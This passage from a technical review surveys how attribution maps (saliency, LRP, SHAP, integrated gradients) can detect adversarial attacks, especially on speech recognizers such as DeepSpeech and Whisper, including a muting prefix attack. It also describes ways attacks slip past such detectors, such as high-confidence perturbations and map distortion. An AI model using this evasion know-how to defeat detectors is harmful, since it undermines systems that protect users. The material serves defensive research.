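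In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) hypothesize instead that a wrong decision depends on a few features with high attribution. They masked the highest-scoring pixels and checked whether the label changed. On handwritten digits, masking the top 20% of attributions changed the label of 19% of the original images and 53% to 72% of the attacked ones, depending on the attack. On photographs, masking the top 0.4% changed the label of 33% of the originals and 71% to 97% of the attacked images with noise spread across them.

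Closeness to the boundary could explain these results equally well, because an input that has barely crossed it might change label under almost any disturbance. Masking the same number of random pixels would help separate the two explanations. The evidence that a few features decide the label is stronger when the attack is a visible patch. Masking the top 0.4% of pixels then changed the label in more than 98% of cases, and most of the masked pixels lay inside the patch. The closest equivalent in speech is a prefix. Raina and colleagues found that Whisper's saliency was concentrated in the prefix when their muting attack succeeded and in the speech when it failed.

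The boundary explanation has two weaknesses. First, an attacker can choose to push an input well past the boundary. Some image attacks have a setting for how confident the model must be in the wrong label, and Yang and colleagues report that the dispersion of scores at the output becomes a poor indicator of an attack when that confidence is high. A targeted attack on speech may do this partly by accident, because it has to change many letters, and the easier ones may be far past their boundaries by the time the hardest one is right. Second, benign inputs can also sit near a boundary. A mumbled word or a bad telephone line can leave a recognizer undecided between two letters.

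### Signal where there should be silence

If an input value is zero, gradient times input gives it a score of zero, however sensitive the network is to it. If an attack adds noise at that point, the score can become nonzero. A saliency map can have a high score at a silent point even before an attack, because the derivative measures how much a change there would affect the output.

This simple account applies to raw samples. Most recognizers use features based on the logarithm of the energy, where silence generally isn't zero. But the logarithm makes noise much more prominent in silence than in speech. For example, noise with an energy of 0.0001 raises the level by 0.0004 decibels at a point in the spectrogram where speech has an energy of 1, but by 20 decibels at a nearly silent point with an energy of 0.000001. Perturbations at a low, even level should therefore affect the features most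 in the pauses. This is consistent with the SHAP maps of Markert and colleagues, in which benign and adversarial inputs differed mainly in the opening frames, before anyone speaks.

If this explanation is right, some attacks should change the map clearly and others little or not at all. Noise hidden under loud speech, for example, mostly avoids the pauses, so it should leave little trace. Fans, traffic and cheap microphones also add noise to the pauses in ordinary recordings, so a fair test would compare attacks with noisy benign inputs as well as clean ones. For Raina and colleagues' muting prefix, which covers the whole frequency range fairly evenly, the noisy benign inputs would be recordings that open with a burst of real static.

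### A transcript that doesn't match the sound

When an attack turns "good morning" into "delete all data", the transcript contains a "t" that the speaker never said. The scores for that letter have to fall on something other than the burst of a real "t", such as the perturbation or an unrelated speech sound.

Maps of ordinary speech are regular enough to make this idea plausible. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) applied a version of LIME to a model that recognizes individual speech sounds. The three audio segments that LIME scored highest contained the true sound 96% of the time. Fucci and colleagues' maps also cover nearly the full length of most vowels. But they match "p" poorly, as they do "f", and the marked areas included the loudest frequency of the "p" burst only 22% of the time.

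Both results are for ordinary speech, so they show what a match looks like but not that attacks disrupt it. Ordinary recognition errors should disrupt it too. If a recognizer mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", part of the transcript lacks proper support in the audio even though there was no attack.

A more basic difficulty is that the defender has to know which sounds are in the recording to notice the mismatch. A person or a second recognizer could identify them, but either could also supply a transcript to compare directly with the first recognizer's. The map would be more useful if the defender could recognize odd scores without knowing the true words, for example because the scores were unusually scattered.

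### A comparison from speaker recognition

In *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition*, Yao, Luo and Zhang (2023) compare the maps of a failed attack and a more successful one, though for speaker recognition, the task of deciding who is speaking. They built the attacks on one network and tried them on a second, the victim, whose weights they treated as unknown. The standard attack, I-FGSM, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Their method also adds random noise and randomly rescales the frequencies before computing each gradient, so that the attack depends less on the peculiarities of the first network. On the pair of networks used for the maps, I-FGSM achieved the attacker's goal in 35.6% of cases and the new method in 60.6%.

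They then used Layer-CAM to map the victim model's score for the true speaker on one recording. The failed I-FGSM attack left the map almost unchanged, while the new attack moved the highlighted area. That difference would help a detector, but the evidence is limited to example maps from a single utterance, with no measure of how far maps shifted across the test set. Layer-CAM also multiplies gradients by activations inside the network, so the shift may not come from the gradient alone.

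Yao and colleagues also mapped the score for the speaker whom the attacker wanted to impersonate, and the pattern was reversed. The new attack's map resembled that of the clean recording, and the failed attack's map looked quite different. A defender would map this score after a successful impersonation, and in this example the map changed less when the attack worked better.

### The missing original

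Demonstrations like this one compare the map of the clean recording with the map of the altered one. Defenders receive only one recording and can't know what its map would have looked like without the attack. They have to judge whether that one map falls outside the normal range for benign inputs.

An attack can be much harder to detect from one version of a recording than from comparing the benign and attacked versions. Suppose that the average strength of a map follows a bell curve across benign recordings, with a standard deviation of 10, and that an attack adds 5 to the average strength of every recording's map. Comparing the two versions would show a rise every time. A detector that gets only one version would have an AUC of about 0.64. If its threshold were set to wrongly flag 1% of benign recordings, it would catch about 3% of attacks.

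Even if the original were available for comparison, a changed map wouldn't prove that the output had changed. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) took networks that tell AI-generated songs from real ones and searched for perturbations below the threshold of hearing that would alter the map as much as possible but keep the predicted label. In tests on 100 recordings and three networks, they could substantially distort maps made with LRP and with Grad-CAM, a method related to Layer-CAM, without changing the label.

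The normal spread comes partly from the recordings, which vary in speaker, words, microphone and background noise, and partly from the model. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained nine versions of a wav2vec 2.0 classifier for each of several tasks, such as identifying the speaker or the intent of a command. The versions differed only in their random starting point and the randomness of training, and they were right at least 99% of the time. The researchers then compared the fifth of the input that each version's map scored highest. The overlap between two versions was mostly below 0.6, compared with 0.2 by chance. LIME was often barely better than chance with 10-millisecond slices. Agreement was much higher when they masked whole words and the task depended on particular words.

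A defender uses one fixed model, so this disagreement doesn't add noise to every decision. But much of the fine detail in a map is specific to one trained copy of a network, so a normal range measured on one copy may not hold for the next, and the defender would have to measure it again after each retraining. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments on three image datasets, adversarial training also changed saliency maps, making them sparser and more variable relative to changes in the model's output.

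## How is a map turned into an alarm?

An attribution map can hold thousands of scores, which a detector has to reduce to one decision about whether to flag the input. Researchers developed most of the ways to do this between 2018 and 2022, on classifiers that give a whole image or text a single label. The detection rates from that work are outdated, but newer detectors still use the same designs. A speech recognizer makes a long series of decisions, so every design needs changes to work on speech.

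These experiments repeatedly use four image attacks. FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error more. PGD repeats smaller steps of this kind while keeping the total change within a limit. DeepFool estimates the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just across it. C&W, which Carlini and Wagner designed before their audio attack, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

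### The spread of the scores

ML-LOO, the 2019 method of Yang and colleagues, relies on their finding that attacked images have more widely spread scores than ordinary ones. To make a map, it leaves out one feature at a time:

$$\phi_i=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $c$ is the classifier's predicted class, $f_c$ is its probability, and $x_{(i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to zero. The detector then computes the interquartile range (IQR) of the scores, which is the upper quartile minus the lower quartile. Two invented maps with eight scores each illustrate the data used in this calculation.

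| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.00, 0.01, 0.40, 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, 0.03, −0.01 | 0.12, −0.08, 0.20, 0.15, −0.05, 0.10, 0.02, −0.10 |
| Lower quartile (second-lowest score) | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Upper quartile (sixth-lowest score) | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| IQR | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 0.11 |

In map A, one feature accounts for most of the decision. In map B, many features push it in both directions. A detector with an IQR threshold of 0.1 would pass A and flag B. The standard deviation is higher for A, mainly because of the single score of 0.40. The IQR doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest scores are. Yang and colleagues tried both statistics, along with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. All three worked well on their images, and they chose the IQR because it did slightly better.

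The choice could matter more for speech. A 0.64-second muting prefix takes up about 6% of a ten-second recording. If all the high scores fell within the prefix and the rest stayed near zero, the map would look like A, and the IQR would miss the attack.

The output's map tends to miss very confident attacks, so ML-LOO also computes maps for individual neurons in the middle layers. It takes the IQR of each map and combines them with logistic regression, a simple classifier. This takes no extra runs of the network, but fitting the classifier requires examples of attacks. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 attacked images and the 1,000 originals.

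The detector was tested against six attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With one of the two networks used, the AUC was between 0.981 and 0.999, and the detector caught between 46% and 96% of adversarial inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the AUC for C&W attacks on another network was 0.958, but the detector caught only 7% of them at the same false-positive rate.

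Using the middle layers fixed one weakness, but the detector still depended on the attacks in its training data. When Yang and colleagues trained it on C&W and tested it on FGSM, it detected 4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 82% after training on FGSM itself. A version that they trained on C&W attacks of mixed confidence had an AUC of 0.988 for very confident attacks but only 0.711 for attacks that stopped as soon as the label changed.

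Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, tried plain thresholds on saliency maps, with no trained classifier. They used PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One of their statistics was MAD. The other was the coefficient of IQR, which usually means the difference between the quartiles divided by their sum. (Precision is the share of flagged images that really are attacks.)

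| Images | Statistic | Flag if | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Coefficient of IQR | below 0.925 | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| MNIST | MAD | above 0.011 | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Coefficient of IQR | below 0.5 | 90.1% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAD | below 0.75 | 99.6% | 93.5% |

A high MAD signals an attack on images of digits, but a low MAD signals one on photographs. This reversal may be partly because MAD grows with the overall strength of the map, which depends on the classifier's confidence. A precision of 82.9% also means many false alarms. If half the test images were attacks, it corresponds to wrongly flagging about 17% of the benign ones.

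The rules also depended on the attribution method. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, produced maps with no usable difference in spread. Bhusal and colleagues considered the approach unsuitable for larger photographs and for C&W attacks of mixed confidence. They also showed heatmaps to two security specialists, one of whom saw little difference between the benign and attacked versions.

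Testing the spread of every frame's map separately can cause many false alarms on speech. With DeepSpeech, a 150-frame recording has 150 maps and therefore 150 interquartile ranges (IQRs). Suppose each benign map has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and one such map is enough to set off the alarm. If the frames were independent, 78% of benign recordings would trigger it. Neighboring frames share most of their input, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the length of the recording. It is safer to compute one number per recording, such as the highest IQR or the average of the top ten, and set the threshold using benign recordings of similar length.

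The normal spread probably also differs between symbols. Markert and colleagues' SHAP maps looked different for letters and spaces, so a blank and an "e" may need separate thresholds. Leaving out features takes only 150 extra runs to score every frame for all 150 decisions, because DeepSpeech outputs probabilities for every frame each time one of the 150 frames is silenced.

### A classifier trained on whole maps

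A trained classifier can use the positions of the scores, which a single statistic discards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried an early version of this in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, where they trained a detector on images together with their saliency maps. They found that detectors trained on strong attacks also worked on weak ones.

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) used SHAP to score the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer instead of the pixels, reasoning that these neurons represent more meaningful features. Each neuron gets one SHAP value for each possible class. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 64 such neurons and ten classes, so every image produced a "signature" of 640 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to tell benign signatures from adversarial ones, using about 19,000 benign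 and 10,000 attacked images.

The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, Fidel and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data at a time and tested on that type. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST. They didn't test an attack designed to evade the detector.

It is less clear how much SHAP contributed. If the values explain the classifier's raw scores, which are weighted sums of the neurons' activations, then each SHAP value is a fixed weight times the difference between a neuron's activation and its average. The 640 numbers would then contain no more information than the 64 activations, which the defender could give to the detector directly. These signatures also can't show which part of the input was manipulated.

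Not all later detectors for images use maps. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 measurements of the image itself, such as its frequencies, edges and textures, and gives them to a simple classifier. It reports high accuracy even on attacks absent from the training data.

Like speech, text varies in length. *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) applied Fidel and colleagues' idea to words. Each text was cut or padded to 100 words, and a SHAP value was computed for every word and class, so a two-class problem gave 200 numbers. The attack, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms until the label changes. Results were reported as F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one score with a maximum of 1. The best detectors scored 0.96 on IMDb film reviews, 0.94 on Yelp reviews, 0.91 on news articles and 0.77 on SST-2,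 a set of single sentences from film reviews.

These detectors didn't transfer well. When Huber and colleagues trained them on one collection of reviews and tested them on another, F1 fell to between 0.42 and 0.71. Half the texts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67 if F1 counts only the adversarial class, as it usually does. Three of the four combinations scored below 0.67.

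A simpler detector from an overlapping group at TU Munich transferred better. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, removed one word at a time and measured how far the classifier still favored its original label $y^*$:

$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i)=f_{y^*}(x\setminus x_i)-\max_{y\neq y^*}f_y(x\setminus x_i)$$

Here $f_y$ is the raw score for label $y$, and $x\setminus x_i$ is the text with word $x_i$ replaced by a marker for an unknown word. If the result is negative, replacing the word changed the label.

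In one example, an attacker altered a negative film review by changing "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke". The classifier then labeled the review positive, with a lead of 4.02 over the negative label. When "tough" was removed, the negative label led by 3.64, and when "silly" was removed, it led by 2.75, so the false label depended on both words. In the original review, the negative label led by 6.89, and it still led by 3.43 without "worst".

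The detector sorts these values, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and passes it to a classifier built from small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 benign and 1,500 attacked IMDb reviews. Its F1, averaged over the benign and adversarial classes, was 92.1 out of 100. Without retraining, it reached 93.1 on news articles, where the model under attack had to choose among four topics instead of two opinions. When that model was an LSTM, F1 was 84.1. The weakest results were again on single-sentence film reviews, with 74.1 for the PWWS attack and 68.5 for the BAE attack. Many voice commands are no longer than these reviews. In a short benign review, one word may decide the label, so removing it has much the same effect as removing an attacker's synonym.

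Mosca and colleagues' classifier, which uses WDR, would be the easiest of these to adapt to speech. WDR needs only the difference between the chosen token's score and the next-highest score, however many tokens the model can choose from. A SHAP value for every feature and every class would give 14,326 numbers per frame for DeepSpeech, which has 494 features and 29 symbols, and Whisper has tens of thousands of possible tokens. A defender could silence one slice of audio at a time, hold the earlier tokens fixed, and record the score difference for each token in the transcript.

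The zero padding would have to be removed, though. A WDR of zero means that two labels are tied, so padding would make a short recording appear to contain many borderline slices. Replacing the sorted list with a fixed number of quantiles, say 20, would avoid this and work for recordings of any length.

Training a classifier also requires many successful attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack could take an hour per recording. At that pace, one machine would need about two months to produce 1,500 attacks.

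### A model of normal maps

The defender can avoid collecting attacks by learning only what benign maps look like. The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If it has seen only benign maps in training, it should rebuild them well and unusual maps badly. For a map $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat z$, the detector computes the error

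$$s=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2$$

and flags the input if $s$ exceeds a threshold.

*Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (Ko and Lim, 2021) uses saliency maps of MNIST digits to detect adversarial examples. It trains ten autoencoders, one for each digit, because a normal map for a "3" differs from one for a "7". Each autoencoder compresses a map's 784 scores into 64 numbers. For a new image, the detector uses the autoencoder for the digit that the classifier chose. If an attack makes the classifier read a "3" as a "7", the detector checks whether the map looks like that of an ordinary "7".

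When attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the average AUC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD. Ko and Lim trained the autoencoders without any attack examples, so they could use the same ones for every attack. They tested only on MNIST, whose tiny images and uniformly black backgrounds make normal maps unusually easy to learn.

Sharma, Xue and colleagues used the same design in network security, where classifiers label traffic as benign or malicious (*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, 2025). They described each traffic flow by 39 features, such as packet size and protocol, and computed a SHAP value for each feature. They then trained one autoencoder on the SHAP values of malicious traffic that had not been altered to fool the classifier. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile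 of the autoencoder's errors on separate unaltered traffic, so they needed no adversarial examples to choose it.

The detector wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered flows. Of the 10,000 flows attacked with each method, it missed 52 for FGSM, none for PGD and 96 for DeepFool. An autoencoder of the same design whose training included FGSM examples wrongly flagged 265 flows and missed between 790 and 3,351.

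These are the best numbers for any design here, but the task is easier than detecting attacks on speech. The data has only 39 features, and the attacks changed some of their scores greatly. Under FGSM, the time between packets rose from the 33rd most important feature to the second. Sharma and colleagues describe no limit on the attacks except the size of the change, so some altered values may be impossible in real traffic. Their table of SHAP values also lists identical numbers for FGSM and DeepFool in all 39 rows. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the comparison between attacks less reliable.

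DeepSpeech suits this design fairly well. Its maps have 494 scores, fewer than an MNIST image has pixels, and the frame being labeled is always in the middle of the window. A defender could train 29 autoencoders, one per symbol, though benign examples of "q" and "z" would be scarce.

This is much harder with Whisper. Training a separate autoencoder for each token is not feasible, so one network would have to take both the map and the token as input. A 30-second spectrogram has 240,000 entries, and the same word can occur anywhere in it, so the defender would first have to estimate where the word is, for example from the decoder's attention weights, and cut out a window around it.

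A large error means only that a map is unusual. If the benign training recordings contain no traffic noise, strong accents or ordinary recognition errors, the detector will tend to flag all of these. The defender can train the detector without any attacks, but the benign speech must be very broad.

### Hiding the highest-scoring parts

The designs so far judge the map itself. Jha and colleagues instead use the map to choose a test: hide the features that supposedly mattered most and see whether the decision survives. They score pixels with integrated gradients:

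$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline $x'$ is a neutral input, such as a black image, and $\alpha$ moves from the baseline to the real input. In the earlier small network with two inputs, the gradient stays the same along the whole path from zero, so the scores are 4 and 6, as with LRP. The detector then works as follows:

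1. Keep the pixels with positive scores and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Replace a small share of them, starting from the top, with their baseline values, and run the classifier again.
3. If the label hasn't changed, hide a larger share and repeat.
4. Record the share at which the label changes, and flag the image if that share is small.

Raising an alarm when hiding the highest-scoring parts of an input changes its label requires no training and no examples of attacks, but it produces many false alarms. In photographs, hiding the top 0.1% of pixels changed the label of 18% of the originals. The digits were more stable, and hiding the top 10% changed the label of 6% of the originals. Among visible patches, Jha and colleagues found smaller ones easier to detect because the high scores were more concentrated.

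*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) adds a guarantee for classifiers that take a vote over many random subsets of the features. If an attacker changes the label by altering at most $T$ features, the method can prove that at least a certain number of the altered features are among the highest-scoring ones. The attacker has to win votes to change the label, and can only influence subsets that contain an altered feature, so those features can't all have low scores. The guarantee could be useful against a short prefix, but not against noise that alters every sample of a recording.

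Masking needs the most adaptation for speech. A photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog after a few pixels are removed, but silencing the frames that matter most for "morning" will probably remove the word from the transcript. This is correct behavior, so an alarm triggered by any change in the transcript would flag nearly every recording.

A better test for speech might look at how the transcript changes. In benign speech, hiding half a second should remove or garble the words spoken in that half-second and leave most others alone. Changes to words several seconds away would be unusual. The muting attack on Whisper should be even easier to detect, because hiding the prefix would make a full sentence appear where there had been no text. With Whisper, the defender should hold the earlier tokens fixed while checking each later one. Otherwise, one changed word could alter everything after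 it, even in a benign recording.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Attribution maps can be noisy, and one remedy is to average the maps of several slightly different copies of the input. In 2021, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, in *SmoothLRP*, applied this to LRP. They made 50 copies of an image, added a different sample of random noise to each, and averaged the relevance:

$$\bar R_i=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}R_i(x+\varepsilon_k)$$

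where $\varepsilon_k$ is the noise in copy $k$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average gives a smoother map. For detection they used the variance, which measures how much each pixel's relevance changes from copy to copy. An attack depends on a precisely tuned perturbation, and they reasoned that random noise might undo some of the tuning and make the relevance less stable.

One study averaged the variance over all the pixels of an image and set a threshold using 20 images and their attacked versions. It then used PGD to attack 300 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The attack succeeded on 253, and the threshold caught 138 of those, or 55%. The study gives no false-positive rate, so the 55% is hard to judge.

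Raulf and colleagues also tried to recover the correct label for the 138 images they caught. They turned the 1,000 pixels with the highest variance white and repeated this until the classifier changed its answer. The new answer was correct for 44 images, about a third of those caught and 17% of all successful attacks. They also noticed that the classifier's predictions varied more across the noisy copies when the image was an attack. A defender could measure this variation without computing any maps.

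Applying this to DeepSpeech would take 7,500 backward passes for a 150-frame recording, because each of the 50 copies needs 150 maps. It would make sense to scale the noise to the loudness of each passage, since noise that hardly affects a loud vowel can drown out a pause. Noise can also change the transcript, and the maps would then vary simply because they were computed for different letters. To avoid this, the defender would have to compute the maps for the symbols that the recognizer chose for the original recording.

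The recovery step doesn't carry over to speech as easily. An image classifier changes its answer once, from one label to another, so the defender knows when to stop. A transcript can change after the defender silences the first few frames and then keep changing, with no clear sign of which version matches what the person said.

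## What has been measured on speech recognizers?

Very few researchers have examined the attribution maps of a speech recognizer under attack. A group in Munich studied DeepSpeech between 2020 and 2022, and Raina and colleagues measured saliency in Whisper while developing their muting attack. The Munich group's only detection figures are accuracies of up to 98% and up to 90%, reported in short summaries of student projects. The Whisper figures are much more detailed, but nobody has used them to build a detector.

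### Attacked recordings in DeepSpeech

Markert and colleagues mainly wanted to understand how DeepSpeech works, so most of their results come from the 360 benign recordings. They also made adversarial inputs with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with Qin and colleagues' masked attack, which they adapted to DeepSpeech.

Adversarial inputs tended to have larger attribution scores than benign ones, especially in the highest MFCCs for saliency and LRP, and in the opening frames for SHAP. Markert and colleagues say the SHAP difference arises because the attack adds even noise from the start, when benign recordings are still silent.

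This description fits only Carlini and Wagner's attack, the only one the paper names when it compares adversarial with benign maps. The paper gives no separate findings for the masked attack, which is the harder test because it hides its noise under the speech. It also doesn't report a detection rate, the number of adversarial inputs, how much larger their scores were, or how many opening frames differed. All its heatmaps of speech show the same benign recording. The paper describes the work on attacks as first experiments.

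Comparing heatmaps by eye can be misleading when they differ mainly in the size of their scores. Markert and colleagues adjusted the color scale for each attribution method and used a fixed percentile for all plots. If the plotting software takes that percentile from each map separately, doubling every score in a map leaves its colors unchanged, and a reader would need the numbers to see the increase.

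Larger LRP and SHAP scores are also hard to interpret because their totals cannot exceed 1. LRP scores ideally add up to the probability of the explained symbol, and SHAP scores add up to the difference between two probabilities. Individual scores can still be much larger than 1 if positive and negative scores cancel, as in these two invented maps with four features each.

| | Scores | Total | Total ignoring signs |
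|---|---|---|---|
| Benign map | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial map | 1.4, −0.9, 0.8, −0.3 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

An attack could plausibly produce the second map, because the perturbation supports the attacker's letter while the real speech counts against it. If so, the amount of cancellation might be a better warning sign than the size of the scores. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report positive and negative scores separately, and it applies only roughly to LRP on DeepSpeech, where biases and the recurrent layer can change the total.

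Part of the increase could come from the new transcript rather than the perturbation. In the benign example, the lowest and highest MFCCs had higher saliency in frames that DeepSpeech transcribed as letters, while saliency was spread more evenly in other frames. An attack that makes the transcript longer therefore adds letter frames. If the highest MFCCs had an average saliency of 3 in letter frames and 1 elsewhere, going from 20 letter frames to 40 in a 150-frame recording would raise their overall average from 1.27 to 1.53, or by 21%, even if the map of every letter stayed normal.

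The LRP maps are some evidence against this explanation. In LRP, letters are associated with higher scores in the low and middle MFCCs, so extra letters wouldn't explain an increase in the highest ones. But Markert and colleagues report that increase for gradient-based methods in general, without separate figures for LRP. A fairer comparison would use maps of frames with the same symbol, such as an attacker's "e" and ordinary "e"s.

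The SHAP finding depends on how recordings begin. Volunteers who read sentences for Common Voice often leave a short silence before the first word. A voice assistant that starts recording right after its wake word may capture no silence, and a call from a noisy street won't begin with a clean one. Measuring the energy of the opening frames might also show the difference, without an attribution map.

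Even the direction of the change may not carry over from one system to another. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) used a version of SHAP based on integrated gradients to explain the image classifier Inception-V3, and found the opposite pattern: the scores were larger for clean images than for adversarial ones. A defender therefore can't assume that large scores signal an attack, and would have to measure the direction on the recognizer in use.

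### Detection figures from student projects

Parracone, who co-authored the DeepSpeech paper two years later, examined whether attribution methods from image recognition could be adapted to audio networks and used to detect attacks. The work was a master's thesis at TU Munich in cooperation with Fraunhofer AISEC, *Visualization Methods for Adversarial Examples* (2020). Its summary reports significant differences between the maps of benign and adversarial inputs, enough to classify inputs correctly "in most attack scenarios", with an accuracy of up to 98%.

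Another student project at TU Munich built on the finding that gradient-based methods such as LRP could detect audio attacks. The student adapted SHAP to audio and used Shapley values to separate benign from adversarial inputs with up to 90% accuracy. SHAP takes far more computation than LRP. Its lower accuracy would be another reason to prefer LRP if both projects used the same recordings and attacks, but it isn't clear that they did.

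Neither project's full text appears to be public. TU Munich's website has a one-paragraph summary of each, but the summaries don't give the number of recordings, the false-positive rate, or the split between training and test data. They also don't mention tests against attacks that weren't in the detector's training data, or against attackers who knew about the detector.

Accuracy alone does not determine the false-positive rate. If half the test recordings were attacks, a detector with 98% accuracy could have a false-positive rate anywhere from 0%, if every error was a missed attack, to 4%, if every error was a false alarm. At 90% accuracy, the range is 0% to 20%.

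Making attacks is slow, which tempts researchers to use small test sets, and these give imprecise estimates of accuracy. Getting 49 out of 50 recordings right is an accuracy of 98%, but it is consistent with a true accuracy of anything from about 90% to over 99%. The words "up to" are also a problem because they refer to the best of several results. If someone tests ten detectors that are each right 90% of the time, using a different set of 100 recordings for each, the best score will be about 94% on average through luck alone.

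A trained classifier could also get a high score by learning the wrong thing. Carlini and Wagner used ten target phrases for each recording in their attacks. If a student did the same and then split the files at random, most test files would contain the same speech as a training file, with a different perturbation. Putting all versions of a recording in the same set, either training or test, avoids this.

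Reusing target phrases creates another shortcut, because the maps of adversarial inputs are computed for the attacker's phrase. If many attacks aimed for "delete all data", a classifier could learn to recognize the maps for that sequence of letters. It would do well in the test and then flag anyone who really said it. To rule this out, the benign recordings would have to include people speaking the target phrases.

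It is also unclear which attacks the 98% refers to. "Most attack scenarios" implies that the method failed in some, but the summary doesn't identify them. If the failures were the masked attacks, the detector would work best against the noise that people can hear most easily. Parracone co-wrote the later paper, but it doesn't repeat the 98% and describes detection as possible future work.

*Adversarial Detection in the Audio Domain* (Choosaksakunwiboon, 2022), a later master's thesis with the same group at Fraunhofer AISEC, developed a different kind of detector, using unsupervised learning in two stages. Its summary doesn't mention attribution maps. The detector worked against a simple attack. It also caught a high share of attacks that took human hearing into account, but with slightly more false positives. That difference is a good reason to report results for such attacks separately when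 testing map-based detectors too.

High detection figures on audio are also possible without an attribution map. Xu, Yu and Chen (2019), in *LanCe*, built a detector that compares a network's internal activations with what is normal for its answer:

1. The network processes the input and chooses a class.
2. The detector reads how strongly each unit in the last convolutional layer responds.
3. It compares this pattern with the average pattern for the same class, measured beforehand on standard data.
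4. It flags the input if the two patterns differ by more than a threshold.

Xu and colleagues report that this method detected 92% of audio attacks. It needs only one run of the network and no backward pass. The activations show which units responded, but not how much each part of the sound contributed to the answer, so they don't form an attribution map. For images, the same work does use such a map to find the region that might contain an adversarial patch. The result is a useful comparison for the students' figures, but the methods can't be ranked because the networks and attacks differ.

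### Whisper's saliency during a muting attack

The evidence on Whisper is more precise, but the attack is very different. Raina and colleagues took 2,939 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and put the 0.64-second muting segment before each one. They then took the first token Whisper produced and computed the gradient of its probability with respect to the audio samples.

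They then reduced this gradient to two numbers, one for the segment and one for the speech after it. Each is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives in that part.

In successful attacks on the tiny model, average saliency was 835 for the segment and 4.80 for the speech, a ratio of 174 to 1. In failed attacks, the speech had the higher average, at 192 compared with 101 for the segment, or 1.9 times as much. The medium model showed the same pattern. In successful attacks, the segment averaged 3,371 and the speech 143, a ratio of 24 to 1. In failed attacks, the speech averaged 803 and the segment 314, a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

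The full results cover eight models, and those with names ending in ".en" handle only English. Each ratio below is the segment's average saliency divided by the speech's, so a ratio below 1 means the speech had the higher average. The last column gives the number of failed attacks, estimated from the published success rates.

| Model | Segment / speech, successful attacks | Ratio | Segment / speech, failed attacks | Ratio | Failed attacks |
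|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 617 / 1.12 | 551 | 61.0 / 65.8 | 0.93 | 9 |
| tiny | 835 / 4.80 | 174 | 101 / 192 | 0.53 | 12 |
| base.en | 3,527 / 6.05 | 583 | 343 / 91.8 | 3.7 | 29 |
| base | 4,946 / 13.9 | 356 | 483 / 509 | 0.95 | 15 |
| small.en | 4,339 / 26.6 | 163 | 727 / 375 | 1.9 | 41 |
| small | 3,502 / 23.1 | 152 | 447 / 356 | 1.3 | 38 |
| medium.en | 3,205 / 123 | 26 | 114 / 812 | 0.14 | 15 |
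| medium | 3,371 / 143 | 24 | 314 / 803 | 0.39 | 65 |

The segment had much higher saliency than the speech in successful attacks on every model. The gap was far smaller in the two medium models than in the six smaller ones. The experiment didn't include Whisper's large model, which has about twice as many parameters as medium, so it is unknown whether the gap shrinks further at that size.

The results for failed attacks are less consistent. The speech had the higher saliency in only five of the eight models, and in two of those, tiny.en and base, the two averages were nearly equal. In the other three, base.en, small.en and small, the segment had the higher saliency. Some of these averages come from very few recordings.

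The length of the recordings explains part of the reversal. Adding up squares over more samples gives a larger total, so if all samples had equal influence, the saliency of the speech would grow with the square root of its length. In failed attacks on the tiny model, the recordings' normal transcripts averaged about 75 words, compared with 18 in successful attacks. At the collection's average speaking rate, 75 words take about 26 seconds, or 41 times the length of the segment. With equal influence per sample, the speech would then have 6.4 times the saliency of the segment. It had 1.9 times, so a typical sample in the segment was still over three times as influential as one in the speech.

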